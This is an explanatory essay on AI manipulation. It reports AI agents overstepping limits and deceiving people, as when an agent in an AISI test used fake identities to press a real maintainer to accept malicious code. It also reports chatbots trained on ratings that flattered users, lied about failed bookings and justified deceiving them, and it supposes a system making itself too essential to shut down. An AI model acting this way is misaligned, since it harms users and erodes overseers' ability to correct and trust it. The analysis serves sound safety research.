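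It is also unclear whether the chatbot was planning. The researchers asked one of their trained models to write out private reasoning before replying. In most cases the reasoning justified the harmful reply as good for the user, and it quite often recommended deceiving users for the users' own good. Openly harmful motives were rare. This resembles planning, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches a reply. The researchers thought training on ratings had distorted the reasoning into a justification for whatever had scored well. The conversations were also too short for much strategy, and attempts to train on conversations of up to ten exchanges were unstable and did not produce much more harm. The experiment is therefore best read as evidence of reinforced manipulation.

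### The GPT-4o update

About six months later, on 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. It had trained the updated model partly on ratings from real users. OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

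OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This fits the experiment with simulated users well, but it isn't a controlled test. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It also didn't say how many conversations were affected, and it described the behaviour as sycophancy, not manipulation. Urging an angry person to act on impulse probably undermines their judgement, while excessive praise for a mediocre poem may only annoy the user.

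Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because users had responded well. Users' approval had therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release the update.

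OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted. The rule was clear enough for people to recognise the violation within days, but it hadn't controlled what the training rewarded.

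### What happens in ordinary conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related harms on a much larger scale. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations that real people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They were looking for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgements with the assistant's, or lead the user to act against their own values.

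The most common severe risk was of distorted beliefs, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, and found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. Some users had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed, and others regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. The researchers think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

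None of these figures measures how often AI systems manipulate people. Distorted beliefs usually arose when the assistant agreed with something the user already suspected, and the assistant rarely made things up. Users typically sought this agreement and built on it. The definition also covers people who let the assistant make their decisions, even if its advice is good. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a doctor, who has the potential to disempower a patient just by controlling access to medicines and information.

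The threshold also makes a large difference. The researchers found a moderate or severe risk of some kind in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. Defining manipulation as steering the user towards some end would presumably give much lower figures. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which reports experiments with real participants, avoids part of this problem by measuring a model's use of manipulative tactics separately from their effect on people.

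The study gives better evidence on whether real users reward harm. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. But ratings were well below average when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted against their own values. This suggests that people often reward harm when they don't notice it and penalise it when they do. It supports the assumption that some real users give gameable feedback, although each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply.

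Favourable ratings don't necessarily lead to harmful training. Developers often train AI systems with rewards from a preference model, which learns to predict which replies people prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts written to invite disempowering replies, generating up to 32 replies to each prompt and picking the one the preference model scored highest. This barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The preference model had been trained to favour helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and its scores encouraged disempowerment less than raw user ratings would suggest, but they didn't reliably discourage it either.

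The researchers also found that disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't identify the cause. New models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or the people giving ratings may have changed.

The evidence that training can reinforce manipulation is fairly strong. A controlled experiment produced manipulation in several models, and real ratings give some support to the experiment's main assumption. The evidence still lacks an experiment that trains a chatbot on real users' ratings in sensitive conversations and compares it with a similar chatbot trained without those ratings. Such an experiment would be expensive and hard to justify ethically.

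### An agent that pressed a real person

The clearest case of planned manipulation comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026, it was testing AI agents, models that use tools to work through long tasks on their own, on a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake online identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer, a real person, refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

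Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that it acted as it did to complete its task. This is close to what we would expect from the convergence argument, because the goal had nothing to do with the maintainer, whose approval became useful only as a means. Past training may have rewarded similar persistence, so reinforcement could have played some part. But planning is the more natural explanation, because the agent was responding to a particular obstacle it met during the task and adapted when someone challenged the code.

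When AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, it said it had never before seen unprompted deception of this severity against a real person (Liu and Gold, 2026, *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*). One such case refutes the claim that AI agents never manipulate people unless asked to.

This evidence is much less useful for estimating how often trained systems manipulate people. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. But AISI counted actions outside the limits of the test, and not all of them involved influencing a person. Most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, so the number of independent attempts at manipulation may be very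 small.

The conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access, turned off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse and not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But this can't be the whole explanation, since agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

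AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its actions affected the real world. The maintainer would have faced the same pressure whatever the agent believed. But if the agent thought the maintainer was part of a fictional exercise, the deception might have been more like bluffing in a game, and the incident would be weaker evidence of how the agent would treat someone it knew to be real.

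## What is manipulation, and does any definition fit every case?

The agent that used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer was manipulative by almost any definition. The booking chatbot that asked customers whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather is harder to classify, because the question contained nothing false and left the decision to them. Philosophers have proposed several definitions that could settle such cases, but each has counterexamples.

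*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026), Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys these definitions. Noggle is also a party to the dispute, having defended his own account since 1996. Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion and coercion, but that contrast isn't enough to define it. Dressing up for a job interview is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, yet few people would call it manipulation.

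### The main definitions

Five ideas about what makes an influence manipulative recur in this literature:

- It bypasses reason. In the strict version, it changes what people do without any input from their deliberation, as people imagine that hypnosis and subliminal advertising do.
- It is hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as influencing people in a way they aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of.
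- It tricks people. For Noggle, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation.
- It puts pressure on people without coercing them. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) describe a patient who takes a drug, though unconvinced, because the doctor would be upset by a refusal.
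- The influencer doesn't care whether it gives people reasons. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative if it aims to be effective and an aim to reveal reasons doesn't explain the choice of method.

The table applies these definitions, as worded, to six cases. Defenders of a definition might dispute some of the verdicts.

| Case | Bypasses reason | Hidden | Trickery | Pressure | Indifference |
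|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system tells an engineer that its shutdown button only clears the logs | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A city supplies households with clean energy unless they opt out | Yes, if it works through inertia | Only if it is hard to notice | No | No | Yes, unless it serves as advice |
| A road-safety film shows real crashes to drivers who already know the risks | No | No | Only if the fear exceeds the danger | No | Only if the makers cared just about its effect |
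| A colleague sincerely praises your work, but only because he is about to ask a favour | No | Yes, if you don't see why | No | Slightly | Yes |
| A therapist uses conditioning to cure a phobia, at the patient's request | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| A charity worker says she wants to move you to pity, then describes a real famine | No | No | Only if the pity is excessive | Only if refusing becomes awkward | Only if she cares just about the donation |

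No case clearly counts as manipulation under all five definitions. Even the lie about the button, which looks like the easiest case, counts under only three.

### Counterexamples and replies

The strict version of the bypassing account misses the lie because the engineer may reason clearly from a false premise. It also misses guilt trips and most other everyday tactics. A looser version, which counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, includes those tactics but also the road-safety film and the smart suit at the interview. Its defenders can reply that fitting emotions are part of reasoning well, so the film doesn't bypass reason if crashes really are that frightening. But they then have to say which emotions are fitting, which is close to the question they started with.

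Some philosophers argue instead that manipulation makes a person's reasoning worse. Massimo Renzo (2025) describes it as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons for action, so that they fall short. This account covers the lie. But people have different kinds of reasons, including moral and self-interested ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that we can't evaluate such accounts until we know which kind they mean.

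Defining manipulation as hidden influence excludes nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which are hard to miss. Klenk adds the case of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies. Buyers may know exactly what the agent is doing and still respond to it. Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield, who defend related views, reply that the manipulator hides the intention, or at least keeps it deniable, even when the influence is obvious. This reply fits Iago, who poses as Othello's friend, but not a teenager who nags for a new phone and openly wants one.

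Klenk also has a practical objection. If manipulation is hidden by definition, exposing it ends it, which encourages regulators to train potential victims to spot it instead of restraining the people responsible. Similarly, an AI system could comply with a ban on hidden influence by telling the user that it wrote a message to frighten them, even if the message remained just as frightening.

Defining manipulation as trickery also excludes nagging and emotional blackmail, since neither has to create a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Noggle replies, in a 2025 version of his account, that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is a mistake just as a false belief is. This fits some cases well, but a parent who is nagged into buying a phone may sensibly decide that a quiet evening is worth the money, and it is hard to say what mistake that parent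 has made.

Defenders of the trickery account also disagree about whose standards count. Suppose a sincere believer in astrology frightens a friend out of taking a flight. If manipulation means inducing a belief that the influencer regards as faulty, the believer isn't manipulating anyone. If it means inducing a belief that is in fact faulty, the believer may be. An AI system could apply the first definition by comparing its message with its own view of the facts. To apply the second correctly, it would also need that view to be right.

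Defining manipulation as pressure excludes lies and other pure misdirection. Defenders of the pressure account can accept this, because most of them claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Joel Rudinow (1978) combined the two ideas by defining manipulation as deception or playing on someone's supposed weakness. In 2021, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind did something similar for language agents, counting an influence as manipulation if it bypasses reason, tricks people or pressures them. They argued that a broad definition leads to safer designs. Klenk objects that a combined definition has the false positives of each part, and that designers would need different remedies for each part anyway. A disclaimer may help against hidden influence but does nothing about pressure.

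Klenk's account wrongly counts the therapy as manipulation, because the therapist chooses conditioning for its effectiveness and not because it reveals reasons to the patient. A defender could reply that the therapy is manipulation but the therapist does nothing wrong. Klenk allows that people might willingly adopt health assistants that use manipulative tactics, and leaves open whether this would be legitimate. The reply keeps the definition intact, but a system forbidden to manipulate anyone would then have to refuse the patient's request.

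The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation*, doubts that a single definition can cover every case. He offers two, intended to capture important cases but not all of them. He also proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation, for which an approximate definition is enough. One of his test cases is a father who urges an adult child to visit by mentioning the years he spent raising him and how little time he may have left. Many people would call this manipulative, but presumably few would want a court to get involved. A law can reasonably leave such appeals out, but developers might well want an AI companion to avoid them.

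### One category, two, or a continuum

Other philosophers have given up looking for a strict definition. Felicia Ackerman (1995) lists features such as deceptiveness, pressure and playing on non-rational impulses, and argues that none of them is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. Shlomo Cohen (2025) agrees, and argues that to call something manipulation is to see its target as a mechanism that someone is operating. How well this image fits depends on features such as exploitation of psychological weaknesses, lack of transparency and unwanted effects on the target. Most of these come in degrees, so influences range from clearly manipulative to clearly innocent, with no sharp boundary.

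A category can lack a strict definition and still be natural if its features usually occur together, as fins and body shape do in dolphins and fish. The features of manipulation often occur separately. A friend can apply peer pressure without saying anything false, and a conjuror can misdirect an audience without pressuring anyone. This suggests that "manipulation" may cover two fairly natural categories, trickery and pressure. That would help designers, who could train a system to avoid each one separately.

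If Cohen is right that influences form a continuum, training an AI system not to manipulate people looks harder. A system that gains from influencing people would have many borderline cases to choose from, and no fact about manipulation would determine exactly where it had to stop.

### Arranging the choice

Default options raise a further problem, because somebody has to choose one. The city must assign some energy supplier to households that express no preference. Similarly, a surgeon has to give an operation's 90 per cent survival rate or its 10 per cent death rate, or put one first when giving both. Some defenders of "nudges", subtle influences meant to help people choose better, conclude that deliberately picking the more helpful option isn't manipulative.

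Some influence on other people is unavoidable, but that doesn't justify every way of influencing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a man called Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a crowded underground train. He is bound to bump into other passengers, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, an AI system that answers questions can't avoid putting some facts first. Choosing an order isn't manipulative in itself, but the system can't defend a particular order merely by pointing out that it had to choose one.

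A manipulator can also change someone's options without deceiving that person. Rudinow describes a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules require her to admit him because the officer asks her to. In the same way, an AI system might make itself so essential to a hospital that its overseers correctly judge that switching it off would be too dangerous. Claudia Mills would not call this manipulation, because she reserves the word for influence on the person's own view of the choice. By her definition, a system could take away its overseers' ability to correct it without manipulating them.

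### Whether the word already condemns

Sunstein distinguishes two ways of understanding the word "manipulative". It might express disapproval of whatever it describes, as "cruel" does, or it might describe a kind of influence and leave open whether that influence is wrong. Sunstein prefers the second view, because manipulating a spouse into reducing a serious risk to her health could be a good thing to do.

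If "manipulation" means "wrongful influence", the concept is value-laden, and nobody can identify manipulation without knowing which influences are wrong. Suppose an interrogator plays on a captured terrorist's guilt to find a hidden bomb. If this is justified, it isn't manipulation under this definition, but saying the same words to an innocent witness might be. An AI system learning this definition would then have to classify two nearly identical conversations differently because of moral facts about the people in them.

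Most philosophers reject definitions of this kind. Allen Wood (2014) holds that moral argument should identify objective facts that give us reasons to condemn an act, so words like "manipulation" are more useful if they refer to such facts. On his view, we first establish that the interrogator manipulated the prisoner and then ask whether the interrogator should have done so.

But a descriptive definition can still rely on values, as some of Noggle's ideals do. Whether a belief is false depends only on the facts. Someone's attention falls short of the ideal when they focus on something less relevant to their choice, and relevance depends partly on what they want. Whether a guilt trip produces too much guilt depends on how bad the original act was. So a system could be trained on the part of the definition about false beliefs without much information about human values, but the part about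 emotions would require at least some moral knowledge.

The definitions that rely least on values tend to be too broad. The evolutionary psychologist David Buss and his colleagues use "manipulation" more or less as a synonym for influence. That category is simple, but a system that avoided all influence couldn't give advice. Cohen's concept is narrower, but it still covers harmless efforts to soothe someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes well, and he concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad. A designer who adopted either concept would need a second rule to decide which cases to forbid, and that rule would have to draw on values.

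Sophie Gibert (2023) argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right, so we can say what is wrong with it without defining manipulation. If she is right, designers could list those rights and train systems to respect them. But she would have to show that every clearly wrongful case infringes a right we have independent reason to believe in, and a list of such rights is itself a statement of human values.

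### Whether a machine can manipulate without intending to

Noggle originally described manipulation as an attempt to lead someone astray, and other accounts also require an intention. It isn't obvious that a chatbot has intentions, particularly if it found its harmful replies by chance, as the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained did.

Cases involving people suggest that manipulation doesn't require conscious intention. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who sends relatives lavish presents when she thinks they are neglecting her. The gifts make the relatives feel guilty, which seems to be their purpose, although Joan never consciously intends it. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to try to get someone to do what you want while being reckless about how you do it. Young children also seem able to manipulate their parents before they can form complicated plans about other people's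 minds.

Some philosophers keep the requirement of intention and say that AI systems manipulate only in a looser sense, or that they exert "manipulation-like" influence. Others attribute the manipulation to designers who failed to take enough care. Klenk's account applies to machines more directly because it depends on a message's function, not on anyone's intention. On this account, a video service's "watch next" suggestion is manipulative if the service shows it because such suggestions keep people watching, and not because they help people decide what is worth watching.

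Klenk's account fits the evidence on trained chatbots, but it may cover too much. Training on ratings preserves both clear explanations and flattering lies because users liked them. Klenk acknowledges that all generative AI could count as manipulative on his account. He suggests comparing a system's actual message with the one it would have sent if the aim had been to reveal reasons to that user. A clear explanation would pass this test and a flattering lie would fail. To run the test, however, an auditor needs a reliable way to produce the second message, which requires already having a good idea of what honest advice looks like.

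The functional definition is still more useful for preventing harm than one that requires intention. A user who takes a chatbot's bad advice is just as badly off if the chatbot had no plan. Intention matters more for predicting what a system will do next, since a system that plans may look for another method when one fails.

### Four things an auditor could measure

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger, 2023) identifies four concepts on which definitions of AI manipulation depend and discusses how each might be measured. It doesn't choose a single definition.

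A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. To find such an incentive, an auditor can draw a diagram of how the system's actions, the user's state and the reward affect one another, then look for a path from the actions to the reward that runs through the user's state. The auditor has to examine the training data as well as the reward, because a language model can learn manipulative habits by imitating people. How easily the system can influence people also matters, as does how far ahead it optimises, since a recommender can't get anyone addicted in a single step. Finding an incentive doesn't show that the system acts on it.

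Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They say explicitly that this implies nothing about its moral status. An auditor could test for intent by changing how the system's actions affect people and checking whether it adapts to keep its influence. Formal definitions of intention also exist, but they generally require information about what the system predicts and prefers, which is difficult to obtain from a language model.

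Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking them can be unreliable, because they may be wrong, and a question about a particular influence can prompt them to say that they noticed it. Carroll and colleagues suggest instead measuring how well people understand the system. This is only a proxy, because even the system's designers may not understand a strategy that it has learned.

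To judge whether a system harmed someone, an auditor has to compare how the person fares with how they would have fared without the system's action. Nobody can observe that second outcome, so the auditor has to estimate it. The person's earlier state is a poor substitute, because people change anyway and often for the better, for example by reading the news.

In the case of the booking chatbot that reported failed bookings as successful, the evidence for incentive, covertness and harm is stronger than the evidence for intent. The chatbot had a clear incentive to hide the error, because good ratings depended on it. The deception was covert, because users couldn't see the booking tool. A real traveller who arrived without a ticket would be worse off than one who had been told the truth. But nobody established that the chatbot had planned any of this, so whether it manipulated its users depends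 on whether the definition requires intent.

### What the European Union prohibited

Legislators have had to choose a definition despite these disputes. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulation by AI systems. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, and Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on it in the same month. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* describes them as non-binding. For the prohibition to apply, all of these conditions must hold:

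- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The Act uses the word "manipulative" to describe what it prohibits. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines describe purposefully manipulative techniques as those designed, or objectively aiming, to influence, alter or control someone's behaviour. Nearly every advertisement fits that description, so the scope of the prohibition depends mostly on its other conditions. Another firm, Wiggin, reports that the line between manipulation and lawful persuasion depends on factors such as transparency, the user's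 consent and whether the system's design undermines autonomy. Consent would count in favour of the therapist in the table, whom Klenk's definition classes as a manipulator.

The EU AI Act takes a middle position on intention, requiring the techniques to be purposeful but not the distortion of behaviour they cause. *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage of the Act, also refers to "the objective to or the effect of" distorting behaviour. Its examples of significant harm are serious damage to physical health, psychological health or financial interests.

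The harm condition makes the prohibition easier to enforce but excludes many cases. A chatbot that encourages an addict to drink might well meet it. The question about the weather in New York probably wouldn't, because a cancelled holiday is rarely a significant harm. An auditing system that talked its manager into an easier task would also fall outside it unless the company lost a lot of money. The condition may be sensible in a law, which has to allow advertising and ordinary persuasion, but it is much less suitable for training AI systems. A system could follow such a rule and still repeatedly steer its overseers in small ways.

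### Where agreement ends

Philosophers agree fairly well about the clear cases. Iago manipulates Othello, and a partner who makes someone doubt their own memory to control them is manipulating that person. Most philosophers also accept that some emotional appeals are innocent and that manipulation can occasionally be justified. Philosophers agree less about outright lies, which some accounts place at the edge of manipulation, next to coercion.

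Definitions of manipulation still differ on whether it has to be hidden, whether open pressure belongs in the same category as trickery, whose standards determine whether a belief or emotion is faulty, and whether the manipulator must intend anything. These differences affect common cases, including defaults, flattery and guilt trips, so a developer who labels training examples has to take a side. The most settled part of the concept is influence through beliefs that the influencer knows are false. A machine could also check this part with the least knowledge of human values.

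Developers might try to settle the remaining cases by asking the public. In 2024, Klenk knew of only one series of studies on how ordinary people understand manipulation. In those studies, Magda Osman and Christos Bechlivanidis found that people's judgements of its impact and seriousness vary with the context. Klenk also warns against letting public opinion settle the matter entirely, because an AI system might persuade its users that covert influence is legitimate persuasion. Their agreement would then result from the manipulation that the definition was meant to exclude.

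## Must a system know a person's values to avoid manipulating them?

Every adviser has to choose which facts to mention first, and choosing well may depend on what the listener cares about. A definition of manipulation doesn't settle that choice. If Armstrong is right that a system usually has to work out people's values before it can keep those people in control, banning manipulation won't spare developers the difficult task of teaching a machine human values.

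### The valet's choices

Armstrong imagines a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, is dividing his estate among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums to look through as he decides. He doesn't have time to see every picture, so the valet could sway him by putting attractive or unattractive pictures of one grandnephew on top. That would plainly be manipulative, even though every photograph is genuine and the billionaire makes the decision himself.

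Even an honest valet has to choose which photographs to put on top. Armstrong first suggests a representative cross-section, but the valet still has to decide what it should represent. If he draws photographs at random, the grandnephew who visited most will appear most often. If he picks ten of each grandnephew, the billionaire may not notice that one of them rarely visited. Which selection is fairer depends on whether visits should count. Armstrong therefore prefers a valet who asks what criteria the billionaire wants to use and picks photographs relevant to them.

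Asking works only if the answer is accurate. Suppose the billionaire says that he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also values flattery. With gentle coaxing the billionaire would admit this, and the valet could then openly include photographs that show who flattered him. It isn't clear whether the valet should coax him, or whether he should take flattery into account if the coaxing fails. In Armstrong's harder version of the case, only very manipulative conversation would bring out the admission, so the valet would have to manipulate his employer to get an accurate answer.

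In another version, the billionaire is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have decided in his prime. But he is in denial about how far he has declined and has a false picture of what he used to be like. The valet could try to serve the man as he is now, as he used to be, or as he thinks he used to be. An instruction to keep the billionaire in control doesn't determine which of the three the valet should serve.

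Armstrong's last example is the hardest. The billionaire now wants to give his money to a good charity, but he has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good. He asks the valet to teach him the criteria and then help him choose. The valet could get him to focus on administrative costs, appeal to his emotions or to his loyalty to his own group, or steer him towards health, animals or economic development. All of these approaches fit the billionaire's vague ideas, but each would probably lead him to a different charity and leave him with different values.

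### Why a list of forbidden methods may not be enough

The valet's difficulty arises in almost any explanation. Someone explaining a complicated subject to a person who knows less about it has to simplify, leave things out, emphasise some points and choose an order. A skilled manipulator does the same, and both can do so without saying anything false.

One response is to ban a list of methods that are clearly wrong. Armstrong's list includes tricking people, abusing them emotionally, threatening them and feeding them slanted or incorrect information. He thinks an AI system could very plausibly learn to recognise and avoid these from examples. But he objects that the ban achieves nothing if the system can get the same result by nicer means. If it could convince anyone of anything in a gentle and enjoyable one-hour conversation, no list of forbidden methods would be complete.

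He concludes that the line has to depend on outcomes. We would compare what the system has led a person to do, believe and value with some idealised version of what that person should have ended up with. To make the comparison, the system needs a view of what the person ought to value.

Armstrong acknowledges two ways to reduce the work. The system could aim for a range of acceptable outcomes instead of a single correct one. It could also know how someone's values depend on a fact without knowing the fact. For instance, it might know that the billionaire should support whichever charity an audit recommends, without having read the audit. Even so, Armstrong thinks the system would have to do "almost all the work" of establishing human values, and he asks why it shouldn't then pursue those values directly.

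The argument depends heavily on the imagined conversation that can convince anyone of anything. Armstrong himself says that the problem matters more as an AI's decisions become more powerful and more long-term. An assistant that can persuade people only by lying or threatening would become much safer if it stopped doing both. Even if no list of methods is complete, we may not have to judge by outcomes, because we could instead look at why the system chose its words, as several of Armstrong's critics do.

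### A prosecutor who reports everything he finds

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives a precise example of influence by truth alone. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. A judge wants a just verdict and regards a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal as equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the model assumes she convicts.) Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but the law requires him to report the full result honestly.

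If he doesn't investigate, the judge always acquits. If he runs an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 per cent of the time. But he does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants:

| | Incriminated | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, so the judge's probability of guilt in those cases is 0.5 and she convicts. The prosecutor wins convictions in 60 per cent of cases, although both know that 70 per cent of defendants are innocent. The judge reasons perfectly and knows that he designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible. Rational belief requires only that her probabilities after the investigation average to the one she started with, and they do: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

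The judge gains nothing from the investigation. She reaches a just verdict in 70 cases, by convicting 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones, which is as many as if she had ignored the evidence and acquitted everyone. The investigation gives her true information, but the prosecutor has chosen it so that all the benefit goes to him.

The same averaging rule limits what he can achieve. When the starting probability is below the judge's threshold, the highest possible conviction rate is the starting probability divided by the threshold, here 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent. With a threshold of 0.9, he could raise the rate only from 30 to about 33 per cent. Steering people with true information therefore works best when they act on weak evidence.

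The prosecutor would not count as manipulating the judge under most definitions that philosophers have proposed, because he creates no false belief, hides nothing and puts no pressure on her. He would under Klenk's, because he chose the investigation for its effect and not to reveal reasons. There is a good case for agreeing with Klenk, since the prosecutor could have run a more informative investigation and rejected it only because it would have helped the judge at his expense.

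To make this criticism we have to know that the judge wants just verdicts, but not much else about her values. Even if she thinks it far worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one, an investigation that always reveals the truth would serve her at least as well as any other. So the example refutes the idea that truthful influence is never manipulative, but it doesn't show that an honest adviser needs detailed knowledge of the listener's values. An adviser who can hand over everything relevant can leave the listener to weigh it. The albums are different because the billionaire can't look at everything, so someone has to decide what is relevant to him.

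*bayesian persuasion*, a post by an economist on the forum LessWrong, connects this model with the dangers of persuasive AI. According to the discussion there, the model may be hard to apply in practice because it needs a list of the possible states of the world. Such a list may be impossible to write in most cases, even for a question as narrow as how much Apple's shares will rise next week.

An AI system might also have more freedom than the prosecutor. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that he can't conceal or distort a result once he has it, and that the judge knows how he designed the investigation. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice usually doesn't know which facts it considered and left out. A trusting user might therefore mistake a biased selection for a fair one, and the limit on the conviction rate would no longer apply.

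### Asking the system what it is trying to achieve

Christiano replied in the comments on Armstrong's post that we can define good behaviour by what the system is trying to achieve, instead of by its surface features or long-term results. Suppose his AI talks with him to make him value X. If asked whether he wanted it to do this without his knowledge, he would say no, however pleasant the conversation was.

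Christiano would therefore ask the system what it was trying to achieve. If it admits that it wants him to believe X, he can tell it to stop, and it will change its behaviour if it accepts correction at all. If it gives a misleading answer, he can ask related questions until he finds an inconsistency. It could avoid this only by telling a consistent set of lies, which would be a much more blatant failure than the original attempt at persuasion. Christiano is optimistic about this approach because it combines a concrete test with a distinction that has no borderline cases. He thinks the definition could be reasonable even if nobody runs the test in most cases.

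The test requires very little knowledge of the user's values. The system has to know that the user objects to hidden influence, and the user can teach it this by correcting it. It doesn't need to know what the user should think about charities or grandnephews.

Armstrong thought this was better than earlier versions of corrigibility, but objected that it doesn't help much when the user wants the system to work out his preferences, as in the charity example. He also objected that a system can easily mislead people with truthful answers. The valet who arranged the albums could truthfully reply that he was trying to help the billionaire write his will as well as possible, as his instructions required.

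The billionaire could still ask why a particular photograph was on top, and the valet would find it harder to answer that truthfully without revealing his aim. So vague answers don't defeat the test if the user is suspicious enough to follow up. A more serious problem is that a system may be unable to report its aim accurately. Williams and colleagues had a chatbot that was trained on users' ratings write out its reasoning, and it mostly justified its harmful replies as good for the user. A system like that could pass Christiano's test without lying, because its answers would match its written reasoning and neither would reveal what training had rewarded.

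### Honest persuasion that goes wrong

Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, gave a counterexample in which an AI conceals nothing. It tells Christiano that he doesn't currently value X but that, on its best understanding of moral philosophy, he probably should. It offers to go through the most important arguments on both sides so that he can decide for himself. The AI is sincere, but it gives too much weight to some kinds of argument, and in trying to make the arguments easy to understand it also makes them very convincing. Christiano could question it for as long as he liked, get honest answers and still end up convinced of something false. Dai notes that the same thing could happen with beliefs about facts or strategy.

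This raises a problem for Christiano's hope that corrigibility has a "basin of attraction", meaning that a nearly corrigible system will accept corrections and so become more corrigible. Dai asks whose corrections count. If they are those of the user as he was at the start, nothing corrects the system once it has changed his mind, but if they are those of the user as he is now, the system can change the standard by which he corrects it.

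Christiano chose the current user. He accepted that the AI, like anything else in the world, can change that user's values. He said the goal is for it to change them in the way the user wants, so that people are no worse off than they would be with ordinary reflection. The AI can be cautious about irreversible commitments, as a person would be. But anyone who has to make a hasty moral judgement risks error, whoever helps them.

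Dai replied that small errors could accumulate. The direction of the errors matters more than their size, as an invented example shows. Suppose a person has 100 conversations with an AI, and each moves their opinion one point towards or away from some view. If the direction is random, they will typically end up about 10 points from where they started. If 60 per cent of the conversations push towards the view, they will end up about 20 points closer to it on average, and if all of them do, 100 points closer. A slight but consistent bias that nobody would notice in a single conversation can therefore matter more over time than much larger random errors.

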